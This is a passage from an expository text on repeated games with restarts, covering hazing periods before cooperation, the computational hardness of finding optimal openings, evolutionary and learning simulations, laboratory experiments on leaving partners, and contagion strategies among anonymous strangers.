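It would be natural to expect the best partnership to improve with every round. An example from Berker and Conitzer shows that this can be wasteful. It has two hazing actions, one with cost 5 and threshold −1, the other with cost 6 and threshold 4, and the total must exceed 10. A game with these payoffs would produce those numbers:

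| Action | Payoff if both play it | Best deviation payoff | Hazing cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Goal | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The partners cannot begin with B, because its threshold is 4 and they have incurred no cost yet. One round of A brings their total cost to 5, so they can then play B, which raises it to 11. If hazing costs could never rise, B could not follow A. The partners would then need three rounds of A, at a total cost of 15, because two rounds cost exactly 10, which is not enough. The best plan therefore gives payoffs of 5, then 4, and then 10 in every later round.

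At δ = 0.99, the players average about 9.89 per round with the better plan and about 9.85 with the other. But the better plan requires slightly more patience, with a δ of at least about 0.94 instead of 0.93. OptRep ignores such differences because it assumes that the players' δ is as close to 1 as necessary.

Although costs need not fall from round to round, the partners can always play the hazing actions in order of their thresholds, lowest first. If a stable plan has an action with a higher threshold immediately before one with a lower threshold, the two can be swapped. The costs incurred before the pair already met the higher threshold, so they also meet the lower one. The higher-threshold action now comes one round later, when the accumulated cost is at least as large as before. Repeating such swaps sorts the whole opening without changing its total cost. With five hazing actions there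 are 9,765,625 possible openings of ten rounds, but only 1,001 of them keep the actions in a given order.

### Coins that cannot make the exact sum

Even with this shortcut, OptRep is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the length of the input could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, including many that most computer scientists believe have no such algorithm. Berker and Conitzer prove this using the unbounded subset-sum problem, which asks whether some given whole numbers, each used as often as one likes, can add up to a given target.

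*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) turns any such question into a game. For coins worth 4 and 7 and a bill of 17, the goal action gives each partner 17. Two hazing actions give 13 and 10, which are less than 17 by the values of the coins, 4 and 7. A player who uses a further action against the goal action gets 33, so the goal action has a threshold of 33 − 17 = 16. All other combinations give so little that nobody would want to use them.

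The partners need a total cost above 16, which means at least 17 because all costs are whole numbers. A total of exactly 17 is possible only if some combination of the coins adds up to the bill of 17. Coins of 4 and 7 cannot make 17, so the least costly opening costs 18, with one round of the first hazing action and two of the second. If the bill were 18, the same construction would give a least costly opening of exactly 18, showing that the coins can pay that bill exactly. Anyone who could always find the least costly opening quickly could therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

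### Why weak hardness is a mild obstacle

OptRep is only weakly hard, which means that the difficulty depends on very large numbers. With payoffs of ordinary size, it is easy to solve by dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of a problem first and stores the answers. Here the smaller problems are to find which totals the partners can reach. In the game with A and B, the partners start at 0 and can play only A, which takes them to 5. From 5 they can play A to reach 10 or B to reach 11. The lowest reachable total above 10 is 11, and tracing the steps back from it gives the opening.

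The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions multiplied by the total required. Ten actions and a required total of 1,000 take about 10,000 steps. Adding one digit to every payoff barely lengthens the description of the game, but the program takes ten times as long. Computer scientists call such a running time pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in how many digits they have. The method would be too slow for payoffs with twenty digits. Few people know the payoffs of a real relationship to more than two or three digits, so this limit should rarely matter.

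Berker and Conitzer also give an integer linear program, a standard format for problems in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Since the partners can play the actions in threshold order, the only unknowns are how many times to play each one. The program minimises the total cost, requires this cost to exceed the threshold of the goal action, and allows an action only if the ones before it have cost enough. General-purpose software can solve the program. In their runtime experiments, both methods were efficient.

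For games with enormous payoffs, an approximation scheme finds a stable opening whose cost exceeds the minimum by no more than a percentage the user chooses. If the minimum cost is 1,000,000 and the user allows a 1% margin, the opening it finds costs at most 1,010,000. The running time is polynomial in the length of the input and the inverse of the margin, so halving the margin raises the bound on the running time by at most a constant factor.

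### Taking turns

So far, both partners have chosen the same action in every round, but in some games they do better by choosing different ones. Suppose a joint project consists of two tasks, and each partner gets 1 if they do different tasks and 0 if they do the same one. No plan in which both always do the same task as each other is stable, because either could gain by switching. They can instead split the tasks forever, which is stable from the first round.

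Fleischmann and colleagues therefore let the partners play different actions. In one of their games, this improves on the best plan with equal actions:

| | C1 | C2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | 8, 8 | 0, 8 | 0, 17 |
| **C2** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 11 |
| **D** | 17, 0 | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players play D, then C2, then C1 forever, each gets 8 per round from round three on. They could do better by alternating from round three, with one playing D and the other C1, so that each gets 17 and 0 in turn, an average of 8.5. A player who left every partner right after receiving the first 17, to avoid the round that pays 0, would get 1, 2 and 17 over and over, an average of only 6.67. In the running prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, alternating pays less than mutual cooperation.

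Turn-taking can also make players want to leave when nobody has broken the plan. Fleischmann and colleagues illustrate this with a game called tightrope walking, in which the row player and the column player favour different sides. If both choose the same side, the player who favours it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If they choose different sides, both fall and get −100. Partners who cannot separate can take turns at any δ, because deviating would make both fall. With restarts, whoever gets 1 in the first round can leave and get 1 again with the next partner, assuming that players keep the same role. Among plans in which nobody falls, the only stable ones give one player 1 in every round and the other 0.

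### Which endings partners can reach

Whether a final sequence, such as taking turns forever, can follow some stable opening depends on each player's average payoff in that sequence. If there is a pair of actions from which neither player could get as much as their average by deviating, sufficiently patient partners can repeat that pair for long enough and then move to the final sequence. If every pair of actions would let at least one player get more than their average by deviating, no opening works at any δ, because that player would gain by deviating in the first round with every partner.

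This condition is more demanding than the folk theorem's. The folk theorem only requires that the others can hold down each player's payoff separately, since they can choose the punishment after they know who deviated. An opening has to hold down both players' payoffs at the same time, because either player might be a serial deviator.

The tightrope game has such a pair of actions. If both players insist on their favourite side, they fall, and a player who gives in gets 0, which is less than the average of ½ from taking turns. The partners can therefore fall once on purpose and take turns from then on. They must be extremely patient to accept this, with δ of at least about 0.995, because the payoffs from taking turns have to make up for the initial loss of 100.

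### Unequal hazing

Even when partners will go on to receive equal payoffs, the opening that minimizes their combined loss may treat them unequally. In a game that Fleischmann and colleagues call "Nose Goes", mutual cooperation gives each player 99, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100. Defecting gains only 1, so a single bad opening round is more than enough to deter it. The round with the smallest combined loss gives one partner 5 and the other 50. Compared with mutual cooperation, they lose 94 and 49, or 143 together. If the opening must treat them equally, the best available round gives both 0, which raises the combined loss to 198.

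If a coin toss assigns the roles at the start of every partnership, each player's expected cost before the toss is 71.5. Fleischmann and colleagues analyse this variant of their model, and their main computational results still hold.

Finding the opening that loses the least payoff is harder when the partners can play different actions. Sorting by threshold no longer works, because the same pair of actions may require more hazing of one player than of the other. A player can also get more than the long-run average during the opening, which cancels some of the earlier hazing. The best opening may therefore build up a very large loss before reducing it, and it can be exponentially long. The general problem is NP-hard by the same coin construction, and it is not clear whether it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

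The search becomes manageable if the final sequence uses only pairs of actions with the highest combined payoff. No round of the opening can then reduce the partners' combined hazing cost, although one partner's cost may fall while the other's rises. The algorithm keeps a table with one cell for each pair of total hazing costs, starts from the cell where both totals are zero, and marks every cell that the partners can reach without giving either a reason to deviate. It never has to visit a cell twice, because a plan that returned to the same cell could skip the rounds in between. If the final sequence has r rounds and the combined cost is at most B, the table has about r²B² cells, so the running time is again pseudo-polynomial. The approach extends to more players, but the running time grows exponentially with their number.

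The game that allowed 8.5 per round fits this special case, since 17 is the highest combined payoff in its table. Measured against 8.5, the opening of D and then C2 costs each partner 14, or 28 in total. A cheaper one exists:

1. Both play D and get 1. Each has now paid 7.5.
2. The row player plays C2 and gets 0, while the column player plays D and gets 11. The totals are now 16 and 5.
3. They start taking turns, and the row player gets the first 17.

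The total loss is 21. The column player loses much less, but is also the first to get 0 when the alternation begins. Having to wait for the first 17 means that less hazing is needed to keep this player from leaving.

### Partners who do not share a plan

All of these algorithms assume that strangers already know the same plan. Players must also be able to see whether a partner has followed it, so the plans specify definite actions rather than random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, where only the winner gets a payoff, no such plan is stable, because a player who knows the partner's next move can always win. Players could choose at random, but a partner who sees only the chosen action cannot tell whether it was random. Fleischmann and colleagues suggest that cryptographic protocols might make it possible to check.

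Russell and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared plan for the running prisoner's dilemma. In their model, members of a large population start with different plans, each of which lists a fixed number of actions and then repeats the last one forever. Random pairs follow their plans and restart when their actions differ, and plans with above-average payoffs spread. If plans list only three actions, the outcome depends only on the initial shares of two plans, defecting forever and defecting twice before cooperating forever. For δ near 1, the population ends up cooperating if it starts with fewer than two permanent defectors for every player with the cooperative plan.

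Longer plans make the best outcome harder to reach. With seven actions there are seventeen stable plans, including permanent defection, and only one of them cooperates in every round after the minimum of two defections. In simulations from 100,000 starting populations, the plans with the largest basins of attraction had longer hazing periods. If one player cooperates from round three and the other waits until round four, the first gets 1, 1 and 0 in the first three rounds and the second gets 1, 1 and 5. In a population with many different plans, someone will always exploit the most efficient one. Solving OptRep identifies the best convention, but a population that learns by imitation will often settle on a worse one.

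A population can sometimes do better than the best shared plan. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe a mixture of early and late cooperators that outperforms any single plan, and they also consider mixtures of three plans. Where a stable mixture of three exists, it is more efficient than the mixture of two with the same earliest cooperators, because the additional late cooperators allow a larger share of early ones.

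### Defectors among the newcomers, and names with a past

OptRep also assumes that all players are alike. Suppose instead that a small share x of those looking for a partner always defect, and that partnerships do not end by accident. In the running game, very patient players then need only one round of hazing instead of two. A serial defector gets 1 in the first round and, in the second, either 5 from a cooperative partner or 1 from a permanent defector, for an average of 3 − 2x per round. A loyal player eventually finds a cooperative partner and gets 3 per round from then on. Without permanent defectors, the two strategies tie at 3.

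Ghosh and Ray (1996) likewise find that short-sighted players make cooperation possible by making it harder to start a new relationship. They distinguish two ways a population can become more patient. More of its members may care about the future, or those who already do may care more. These changes have very different effects on how much cooperation the players can sustain. In the one-round example, replacing the last permanent defectors with patient players would remove the deterrent, while a higher δ among the patient players would strengthen it.

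The defectors need not be a separate type of person. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2010), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Games with Social Norms*, let players choose any degree of cooperation and find an efficient equilibrium that withstands evolutionary pressure and in which a cooperative strategy coexists with short-sighted defection. Rob and Yang (2005), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, assume fixed types and show that long-term relationships can then support cooperation without a central device to coordinate the players. An algorithm that looks for one plan for identical players is unsuited to populations like these.

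Finally, the past may be only partly hidden. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies online communities where everyone can see what the user of each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. Players meet a random partner in every round. If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who had recently misbehaved. With free names, players can easily shed a bad reputation, so established players must haze newcomers, treating them badly until they have earned a good record.

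These dues waste less than mutual defection. In Friedman and Resnick's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. When a newcomer cooperates and an established player defects, the newcomer gets −1 and the established player gets 2. Their total is 1 less than under mutual cooperation, while mutual defection would make it 2 less. Part of the newcomer's loss goes to the established player, which is impossible when both partners are starting afresh.

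A threat to stop cooperating after any defection would let everyone trust newcomers, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for the whole community. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium can achieve substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. They also consider two changes to the rules. One is an entry fee for each new name, which would make newcomers trustworthy but keep out people who have little to gain from joining. The other is a certificate provider that uses encryption to give each person exactly one pseudonym per community, unconnected to their real name. Players who chose such a pseudonym could cooperate as fully as under their real names, and newcomers would not have to pay dues.

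## Whether freedom to leave raises or lowers cooperation

Freedom to leave harms cooperation because defectors can escape punishment, which is why stable partnerships need a hazing period. It also helps cooperation because cooperators can escape defectors. We can't tell from the equilibrium conditions which effect is larger, because when everyone follows the same stable plan, there are no defectors to escape. To compare them, we need populations with both cooperators and defectors.

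### A hundred automata, with and without an exit

Graser and colleagues simulate such populations, representing each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state specifies an action (cooperate, defect or leave), and the partner's action determines the next state. Grim trigger, for example, needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting forever. Mutations can eventually turn any automaton into any other, so strategies can evolve that the researchers never thought of.

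Graser and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by b. The population has 100 players, and after each round a pair stays together with probability δ unless one of them leaves. Occasionally the program breaks up a pair and replaces its members, usually with copies of strategies that have done well, but about once in 250 times with a mutant. They ran the simulation with and without the option to leave, for values of δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and b from 1 to 6.

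Averaged over all these games, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave. This is a relative increase, so an average cooperation rate of 30%, for example, would rise to about 43%. The figure depends on the largest b included, because when cooperation is very beneficial, it is common with or without an exit and the proportional difference is smaller. Extending the range to b = 7 therefore lowers the figure, and stopping at b = 5 raises it. Cooperation was at least as high with the exit as without it at every combination of b and δ, which is a more robust finding than the average.

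### Harmless mutants that let in harmful ones

No cooperative equilibrium in these simulations lasts forever. In the running game, the members of a population might defect for two rounds with each new partner, then cooperate, and leave anyone who defects after that. A mutation could then produce a player who behaves the same way but never leaves. Since nobody defects after round two, this player does exactly as well as the others, and its descendants can multiply by luck. In a population of 100, they have a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If they do, nobody punishes defection any more, and a player who always defects can get 5 per round from round three on.

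This is an indirect invasion, in which a harmless mutant makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. Graser and colleagues prove that every equilibrium made up of finitely many strategies is open to indirect invasion, whether or not players can leave. Populations therefore keep moving between cooperation and universal defection. How much they cooperate on average depends on how long they spend in each state, and the option to leave affects both lengths of time.

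Freedom to leave shortens the periods of universal defection. Without it, a population of permanent defectors can drift towards a strategy that defects first but cooperates once its partner has. A mutant that cooperates from the start then gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round. In the running example, this is better than getting 1 per round only if δ is above 1/3.

When players can leave, a population has a second way to escape universal defection, and it works at any δ. Players who defect once and leave get 1 per round, the same as players who always defect, so the population can drift towards them. A mutant may then appear that defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates if its partner has stayed too. It loses nothing against players who leave, because it never cooperates with them, and when it meets another like it, both get 3 per round after the first. In simulations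 at δ = 0.9, populations escaped universal defection sooner on average when players could leave.

### Cooperators who end up together

The option to leave can also make established cooperation last longer, because cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors. A cooperator is then more likely to have a cooperating partner than under random matching.

To see how much this matters in the running game, suppose cooperators defect for two rounds and then cooperate, while defectors always defect and never choose to leave. If both players want to stay, their pair has an 80% chance of surviving each round. In one population, cooperators leave if their partner defects in the cooperative phase. In the other, they cannot leave and instead defect until chance separates the pair. The table gives average payoffs per round.

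| Defectors in the population | Cooperators who leave | Defectors they meet | Cooperators who stay and defect | Defectors they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 2.28 | 2.05 | 2.28 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

When defectors are rare, leaving punishes them less than retaliating does. A defector whose partner leaves can soon find another cooperator to exploit, and averages a payoff of 2.05, compared with 1.51 when its partner stays and retaliates. But when defectors are common, the option to leave helps cooperators more than it helps defectors. With 90% defectors, cooperators who can leave spend 27% of their rounds with each other, compared with 10% if they cannot leave. They do better than the defectors and become more common, whereas cooperators who cannot leave do worse and die out.

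Graser and colleagues also let cooperators who leave defectors compete with cooperators who stay and retaliate, in a population where everyone is allowed to leave. Those who leave do better unless defectors are so common that a new partner would probably defect too. In that case both kinds of cooperators are already losing ground to the defectors.

The advantage of sorting disappears if mutations are extremely rare. A harmless mutant then either dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives. Once it has taken over, nobody punishes defection, so it no longer matters whether the old population punished by leaving or by defecting. Sorting protects cooperation only if some players who leave defectors are still present when the defectors arrive.

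### Imitation and the replicator equation

In their model of players who imitate successful plans, Russell and colleagues use the replicator equation, a standard description of evolution in large populations. If x is the share of players who follow a plan, f is that plan's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

rate of change of x = x(f − f̄).

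If 20% of the players follow a plan that gets 2.5 when the population average is 2, the plan spreads at a rate of 0.2 × (2.5 − 2) = 0.1. Its spread changes the population, and therefore the payoffs of all plans. A plan with a below-average payoff declines, and one that nobody follows never appears.

Where the population ends up can depend on where it starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting shares that lead to it. The basin's size is the chance of reaching that equilibrium when every combination of starting shares is equally likely.

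If each plan has m actions, the last of them repeated forever, there are 2^m plans. For very patient players in the running game, 1 + 2^(m−3) of them are stable. One is permanent defection, and the others all begin with the two defections that hazing requires and end in cooperation. Each of the m − 3 actions in between can be either cooperation or defection, since further defections only add to the hazing. There are therefore two stable plans when m is 3, three when m is 4, and 129 when m is 10.

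Longer plans make the population less likely to end up in permanent defection. Russell and colleagues show this by comparing permanent defectors with players who defect m − 1 times and then cooperate. The two do equally well against any other plan, because both exploit a partner who cooperates earlier, so only meetings within and between these two groups can change the ratio between them. For δ close to 1, permanent defectors gain on the late cooperators only if they outnumber them by more than 2(m − 2) to one.

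With three actions, where the ratio is two to one, permanent defection wins from exactly a third of all starting points. With seven actions, the ratio is ten to one, so permanent defection wins from at most one starting point in eleven. This share approaches zero as plans get longer. However, a randomly chosen starting point usually contains a fair number of late cooperators. A real population in which nearly everyone defects may not, in which case it would keep defecting.

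Longer plans also shrink the basin of attraction of the most efficient plan, and populations tend to settle on more hazing than they need. This lowers payoffs only slightly if players are patient and partnerships never end by accident. At δ = 0.99, defecting six times before cooperating gives an average payoff of 2.88 per round, compared with 2.96 for defecting twice. If 10% of partnerships also restart by accident after each round, the averages fall to 2.00 and 2.59.

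Accidental restarts also weaken the result about permanent defection. Longer plans help late cooperators by giving them more rounds with a payoff of 3 instead of 1, but partnerships that often restart rarely last that long. With a 10% chance of an accident, permanent defectors do better whenever they outnumber late cooperators by more than sixteen to one, however long the plans are. With a 40% chance, they do better whenever they outnumber late cooperators at all. The basin of permanent defection therefore no longer has to shrink to nothing as plans get longer.

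Russell and colleagues leave out the sorting that matters so much in the simulations with automata. They calculate payoffs as if two players with different plans met again after every restart, so a cooperator cannot replace a defector with a better partner.

### Agents that learn when to leave

Players can also learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let 20 computer agents play the running game in episodes of 20 rounds. In each round, every agent first decides whether to stay with its partner, then whether to cooperate. The agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates the estimates after every reward. They see only what their partner did in the previous round, and they have to learn when to leave.

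In the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. Over the next few thousand, many learned Out-for-Tat, the rule of staying with a partner who cooperated and leaving one who defected. Others learned always to stay. Cooperation spread only after that, reaching nearly 80% after 100,000 episodes and levelling off at about 85% in longer runs. When the program reshuffled all pairs at random in every round, defection quickly took over.

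Leung and Turrini explain the order by noting that Out-for-Tat is easy to learn, because staying with a cooperator is always worthwhile and an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector. Once enough agents follow the rule, cooperators find each other and stay together, which makes cooperation worth learning.

These agents don't need a hazing period, but they have more information than the players in the restart models. An agent sees a new partner's last move, even though it was against someone else. A defector who moves on may therefore face retaliation from the next partner for its most recent defection.

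### What people do when they can leave

Freedom to leave looks less helpful to cooperation in experiments with people. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 264 students in Beijing played a prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. In one treatment, pairs stayed together until chance separated them, with probability 1/6 after each round. In another, either partner could also leave. In a third, everyone got a new partner every round.

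Over the first 60 rounds, the students cooperated 72% of the time when they could not leave, 56% when they could, and 32% when they changed partners every round. When they could not leave, cooperation rose from 64% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the last ten, while it stayed almost level when they could. Each of the comparison treatments used only one group of students, so the exact rates may partly depend on who was in the group.

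Honhon and Hyndman's *Flexibility and Reputation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2020) also found that cooperation was highest with fixed partners, lower when subjects could dissolve the relationship, and lowest with random matching. Information about past behaviour substantially raised cooperation in the two settings where partners changed, whether it came from other subjects' ratings or from a record of actions. With fixed partners, only the ratings raised cooperation.

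Leaving helped the automata but not the students, probably in part because they started from different levels of cooperation. The simulated populations repeatedly fall into universal defection, and being able to leave helps them out of it. The students never faced universal defection, since most of those with fixed partners cooperated from the beginning.

The students also used the exit less consistently than Out-for-Tat would require. They stayed with a partner 92% of the time after the partner cooperated and 53% of the time after the partner defected. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if everyone left after every defection, cooperators and defectors would coexist, with cooperators making up 82% of the population. Defectors would survive because they are always looking for a new partner, while most cooperators are in lasting pairs. Only about 54% of the players looking for a partner would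 be cooperators, so anyone who left a cooperator would risk meeting a defector next. But if fewer than about 18% of the population cooperated at the start, everyone would end up defecting.

Leaving has different effects when it doesn't lead to a new partner. In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu (2016) ran 20 sessions with 291 subjects in which either partner could end the relationship, after which both received a fixed payment per round. Mutual cooperation paid each partner $1.47 per round on average, and mutual defection paid $1.15. Subjects saw only whether their joint project succeeded, which depended partly on luck. The table gives cooperation rates for some of the treatments, counting ended partnerships as not cooperating.

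| Payment per round after leaving | Subjects | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to leave | 43 | 49% | 42% |
| $0.75 | 43 | 63% | 57% |
| $0.95 | 16 | 83% | 71% |
| $1.05 | 16 | 63% | 47% |
| $1.25 | 42 | 60% | 47% |
| $1.35 | 16 | 53% | 41% |

Here the option to leave generally raised cooperation. When the payment for leaving was $0.75, leaving punished the partner but also hurt the player who left, and subjects rarely did it. They left much more often once the payment rose above $1, the least a defector could get in any round. On a scale where mutual defection is 0% and mutual cooperation is 100%, efficiency averaged about 47% for payments below $1 and 24% at $1.05. It rose again with higher payments, mostly because ending the partnership then cost less.

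Wilson and Wu also varied who benefited from a break-up. When the partner who left got $1.25 per round and the other got $0.75, most subjects left at the first opportunity, although mutual defection would have paid them more on average than both leaving. When the larger payment went to whichever partner had cooperated more, cooperation and efficiency were the highest in the experiment. The option to leave can therefore support cooperation if defectors expect to lose money from a break-up.

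Freedom to leave a partner also differs from freedom to choose one. In *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), subjects formed partnerships by mutual consent, which strongly increased cooperation and allowed long-lasting partnerships to form. When subjects could also write to each other in a common chat room, promises were important in forming and keeping partnerships. *Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2013) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments where both sides could choose. Cooperators found each other, and selfish players cooperated for a while to attract good partners, then defected near the end.

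In *Better stuck together or free to go*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) had pairs contribute to a common project and varied how hard it was to leave. Making it harder to leave raised overall welfare. When leaving was easy, subjects left more often than was good for them, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave first. *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships* likewise reports that, in a game about supplying goods under uncertain demand, pairs who were bound together earned more on average.

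### Whether people build trust gradually

The theory of restarts predicts that new partners will defect for a while, stay together anyway, and then begin to cooperate. In Zhang and colleagues' game, one opening round of mutual defection would be enough. But the students ended 67% of the partnerships in which both had just defected. They seem to have treated defection as a reason to leave rather than as a normal start, although the figure covers all rounds of a partnership, not just the first.

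This behaviour fits a population in which the risk of meeting a defector, rather than hazing, deters players from leaving. In such a population, a player who hazed a new partner by defecting at first would look like a permanent defector and might lose a good partner.

People do seem to start more cautiously when the game lets them choose how much to risk. In *Finding cooperators*, Bernard, Fanning and Yuksel studied a repeated game in which one player offers a gift and the other decides how much to give back. When the giver could neither replace the partner nor reduce the gift later, cooperation started lower than when gifts could shrink. Being able to replace a partner made no difference at first but increased cooperation in the long run, as one would expect if players need time to sort themselves into good pairs.

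In *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, players decide separately how much to entrust to a partner and whether to cooperate. Cooperation was consistently very high across six studies, averaging about 95% in some. A player can begin by entrusting a small amount and cooperating, which reveals more about a partner's intentions than a round of mutual defection does, and at a smaller loss.

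## Cooperation among randomly matched strangers

Suppose now that players can't choose to stay with a good partner. A fixed population plays the running prisoner's dilemma, and after every round all the players are randomly sorted into new pairs. Players don't recognise one another and know only what happened in their own matches, so a cheated player can't find the cheat again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, nevertheless gave an example in which such a community sustains cooperation.

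### How one defection comes back

The strategy is grim trigger applied to the whole population. Each player cooperates until they defect or meet a defector, then defects against everyone forever. Suppose there are four players, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee. In round one, Ann defects against Bob and gets 5, while Cal and Dee cooperate with each other. In round two, Ann and Bob both defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, get 1 each, and face the same odds again in round three. With probability 2/3 each of them meets either Cal or Dee and gets 5, and from then on all four players defect.

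Ann therefore exploits Bob at once and, sooner or later, one of the other two. After that she gets 1 per round. Each cooperator she meets is worth 4 more to her than a defector would be. The first comes immediately, and the second has a discounted weight of 2δ/(3 − δ). If she had kept cooperating, she would have got 2 more than the mutual-defection payoff in every round, so defecting does not pay if

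2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 8δ/(3 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.69. Two fixed partners need only 0.5.

*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) shows how to calculate the threshold for any population size. The table lists it for the running game. The last column gives the threshold for players who do recognise each other and play a separate grim trigger with each partner. With N players, they meet any given partner only once in N − 1 rounds on average, so they need δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

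| Players | δ needed with contagion | δ needed with separate grim triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

Contagion requires much less patience from players than the size of a large population suggests, because the number of defectors almost doubles in each of the early rounds. Ten doublings turn one defector into about a thousand. For any fixed δ, however, the breakdown reaches the first defector too late to deter them if the population is large enough.

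### Why victims must pass the punishment on

These thresholds only ensure that nobody wants to defect first. For the threat to be credible, Bob must also want to defect in round two against people who have done nothing to him. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains that he might not, because he knows that at most one other player has started defecting, and by cooperating he can slow the spread and benefit from the remaining cooperators for longer.

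In the running game with four players, Bob does want to defect. If he cooperates, he gives up 2 against a cooperator and 1 against Ann, or about 1.67 on average. In return he gets a 2/9 chance of exploiting a cooperator in round three, which is worth at most 0.89 on average.

If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 3.1, cooperating in round two lowers Bob's payoff by only 0.1 against a cooperator and still by 1 against Ann, an average of 0.4. The 2/9 chance of getting 3.1 instead of 1 in round three adds 0.467δ to his expected payoff. Bob therefore prefers not to punish if δ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. More patience makes the threat to punish less credible here, because a patient player cares more about preserving cooperation.

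Kandori's solution is to assume that cooperating with a defector brings a very large loss, so a player who has seen a defection won't risk cooperating. Camera and Gioffré calculate that, in a population of N, a loss of N − 2 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is always large enough. In the running game that gain is 2, so the guaranteed loss for a population of 1,000 is 1,996. Smaller losses are also enough in many games, including the four-player example with a temptation of 5, but the loss that works in every game becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

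### A public amnesty

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed the need for such large losses by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number. If it is high enough, all players ignore the past and cooperate again. Bob then gains less from slowing the spread, since this amnesty may restore cooperation anyway.

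With a temptation of 3.1 and δ = 0.9, Bob's benefit from cooperating is 0.42, slightly more than the 0.4 he gives up by doing so. A 10% chance of amnesty after each round lowers the benefit to 0.38, so he is willing to punish. Ann still has no reason to defect first, because she would gain only 0.1 by it. Ellison proved that sufficiently patient players can always find a chance of amnesty that meets both conditions. The proof relies on defection becoming more attractive as more players defect, because one more infected player then makes less difference. So if the amnesty leaves a player indifferent between cooperating and starting a breakdown, anyone who has already seen a defection will want to continue the breakdown.

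The players can do without the public random number by splitting the rounds into separate games. For example, they can treat odd and even rounds as two games, so that a defection in an odd round affects only later odd rounds. At δ = 0.9, the next round of the same game then has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, and Bob's benefit again falls to 0.38. At δ = 0.99, they would need sixteen games.

The amnesty also limits the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection eventually ends cooperation for everyone. In the running game with four players and δ = 0.9, a 20% chance of amnesty still deters defection, and a breakdown then lasts five rounds on average. Ellison showed that for a fixed population, patient players stay close to full cooperation if independent mistakes are rare enough.

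### From cooperation to a folk theorem

Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best reply whatever the other player does. Pei contrasts this with a market in which buyers and sellers meet at random. If the buyer trusts the seller and the seller makes an effort, both get 1. If the buyer trusts the seller and the seller makes no effort, the seller gets 2 and the buyer gets −1. A buyer who refuses to trust gets 0. A buyer who has been cheated once expects the next seller to make an effort, and so has no reason to pass the punishment on by refusing to trust that seller.

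Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz solved this problem in 2019 by delaying the punishment. Buyers ignore poor goods during a long opening phase and stop buying only afterwards. By then, a cheated buyer can assume that cheating began early and many others have also been cheated. Refusing to buy is worthwhile if the buyer expects most sellers to make no effort from then on.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) extended the result to nearly all stage games and to all feasible payoffs above minmax, without records, messages or public random numbers. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) illustrates how players can reward or punish individuals without knowing who they are. Suppose one player is supposed to defect for a long stretch while everyone else cooperates. If someone else defects too, the others will meet defectors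 about twice as often as expected, and with enough rounds they will notice.

### A few permanent defectors

Counting defectors works only if players know how many to expect. Ellison had warned that contagion would fail if one "crazy" player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no other strategy does much better in large anonymous populations. If each player has a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, the rational players also defect almost all the time, however patient they are.

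Suppose Ann is rational but always defects. The others cannot tell this apart from a population with one more permanent defector, so they can deter her only if they cooperate less whenever there is one more defector. But if the number of permanent defectors is hard to predict, they will often punish people for defectors who were there from the start. In the running game, a strategy that deters Ann whatever the number of permanent defectors loses at least a quarter of the remaining gains from cooperation for each additional permanent defector, so with ten of them less than 6% of the gains are left.

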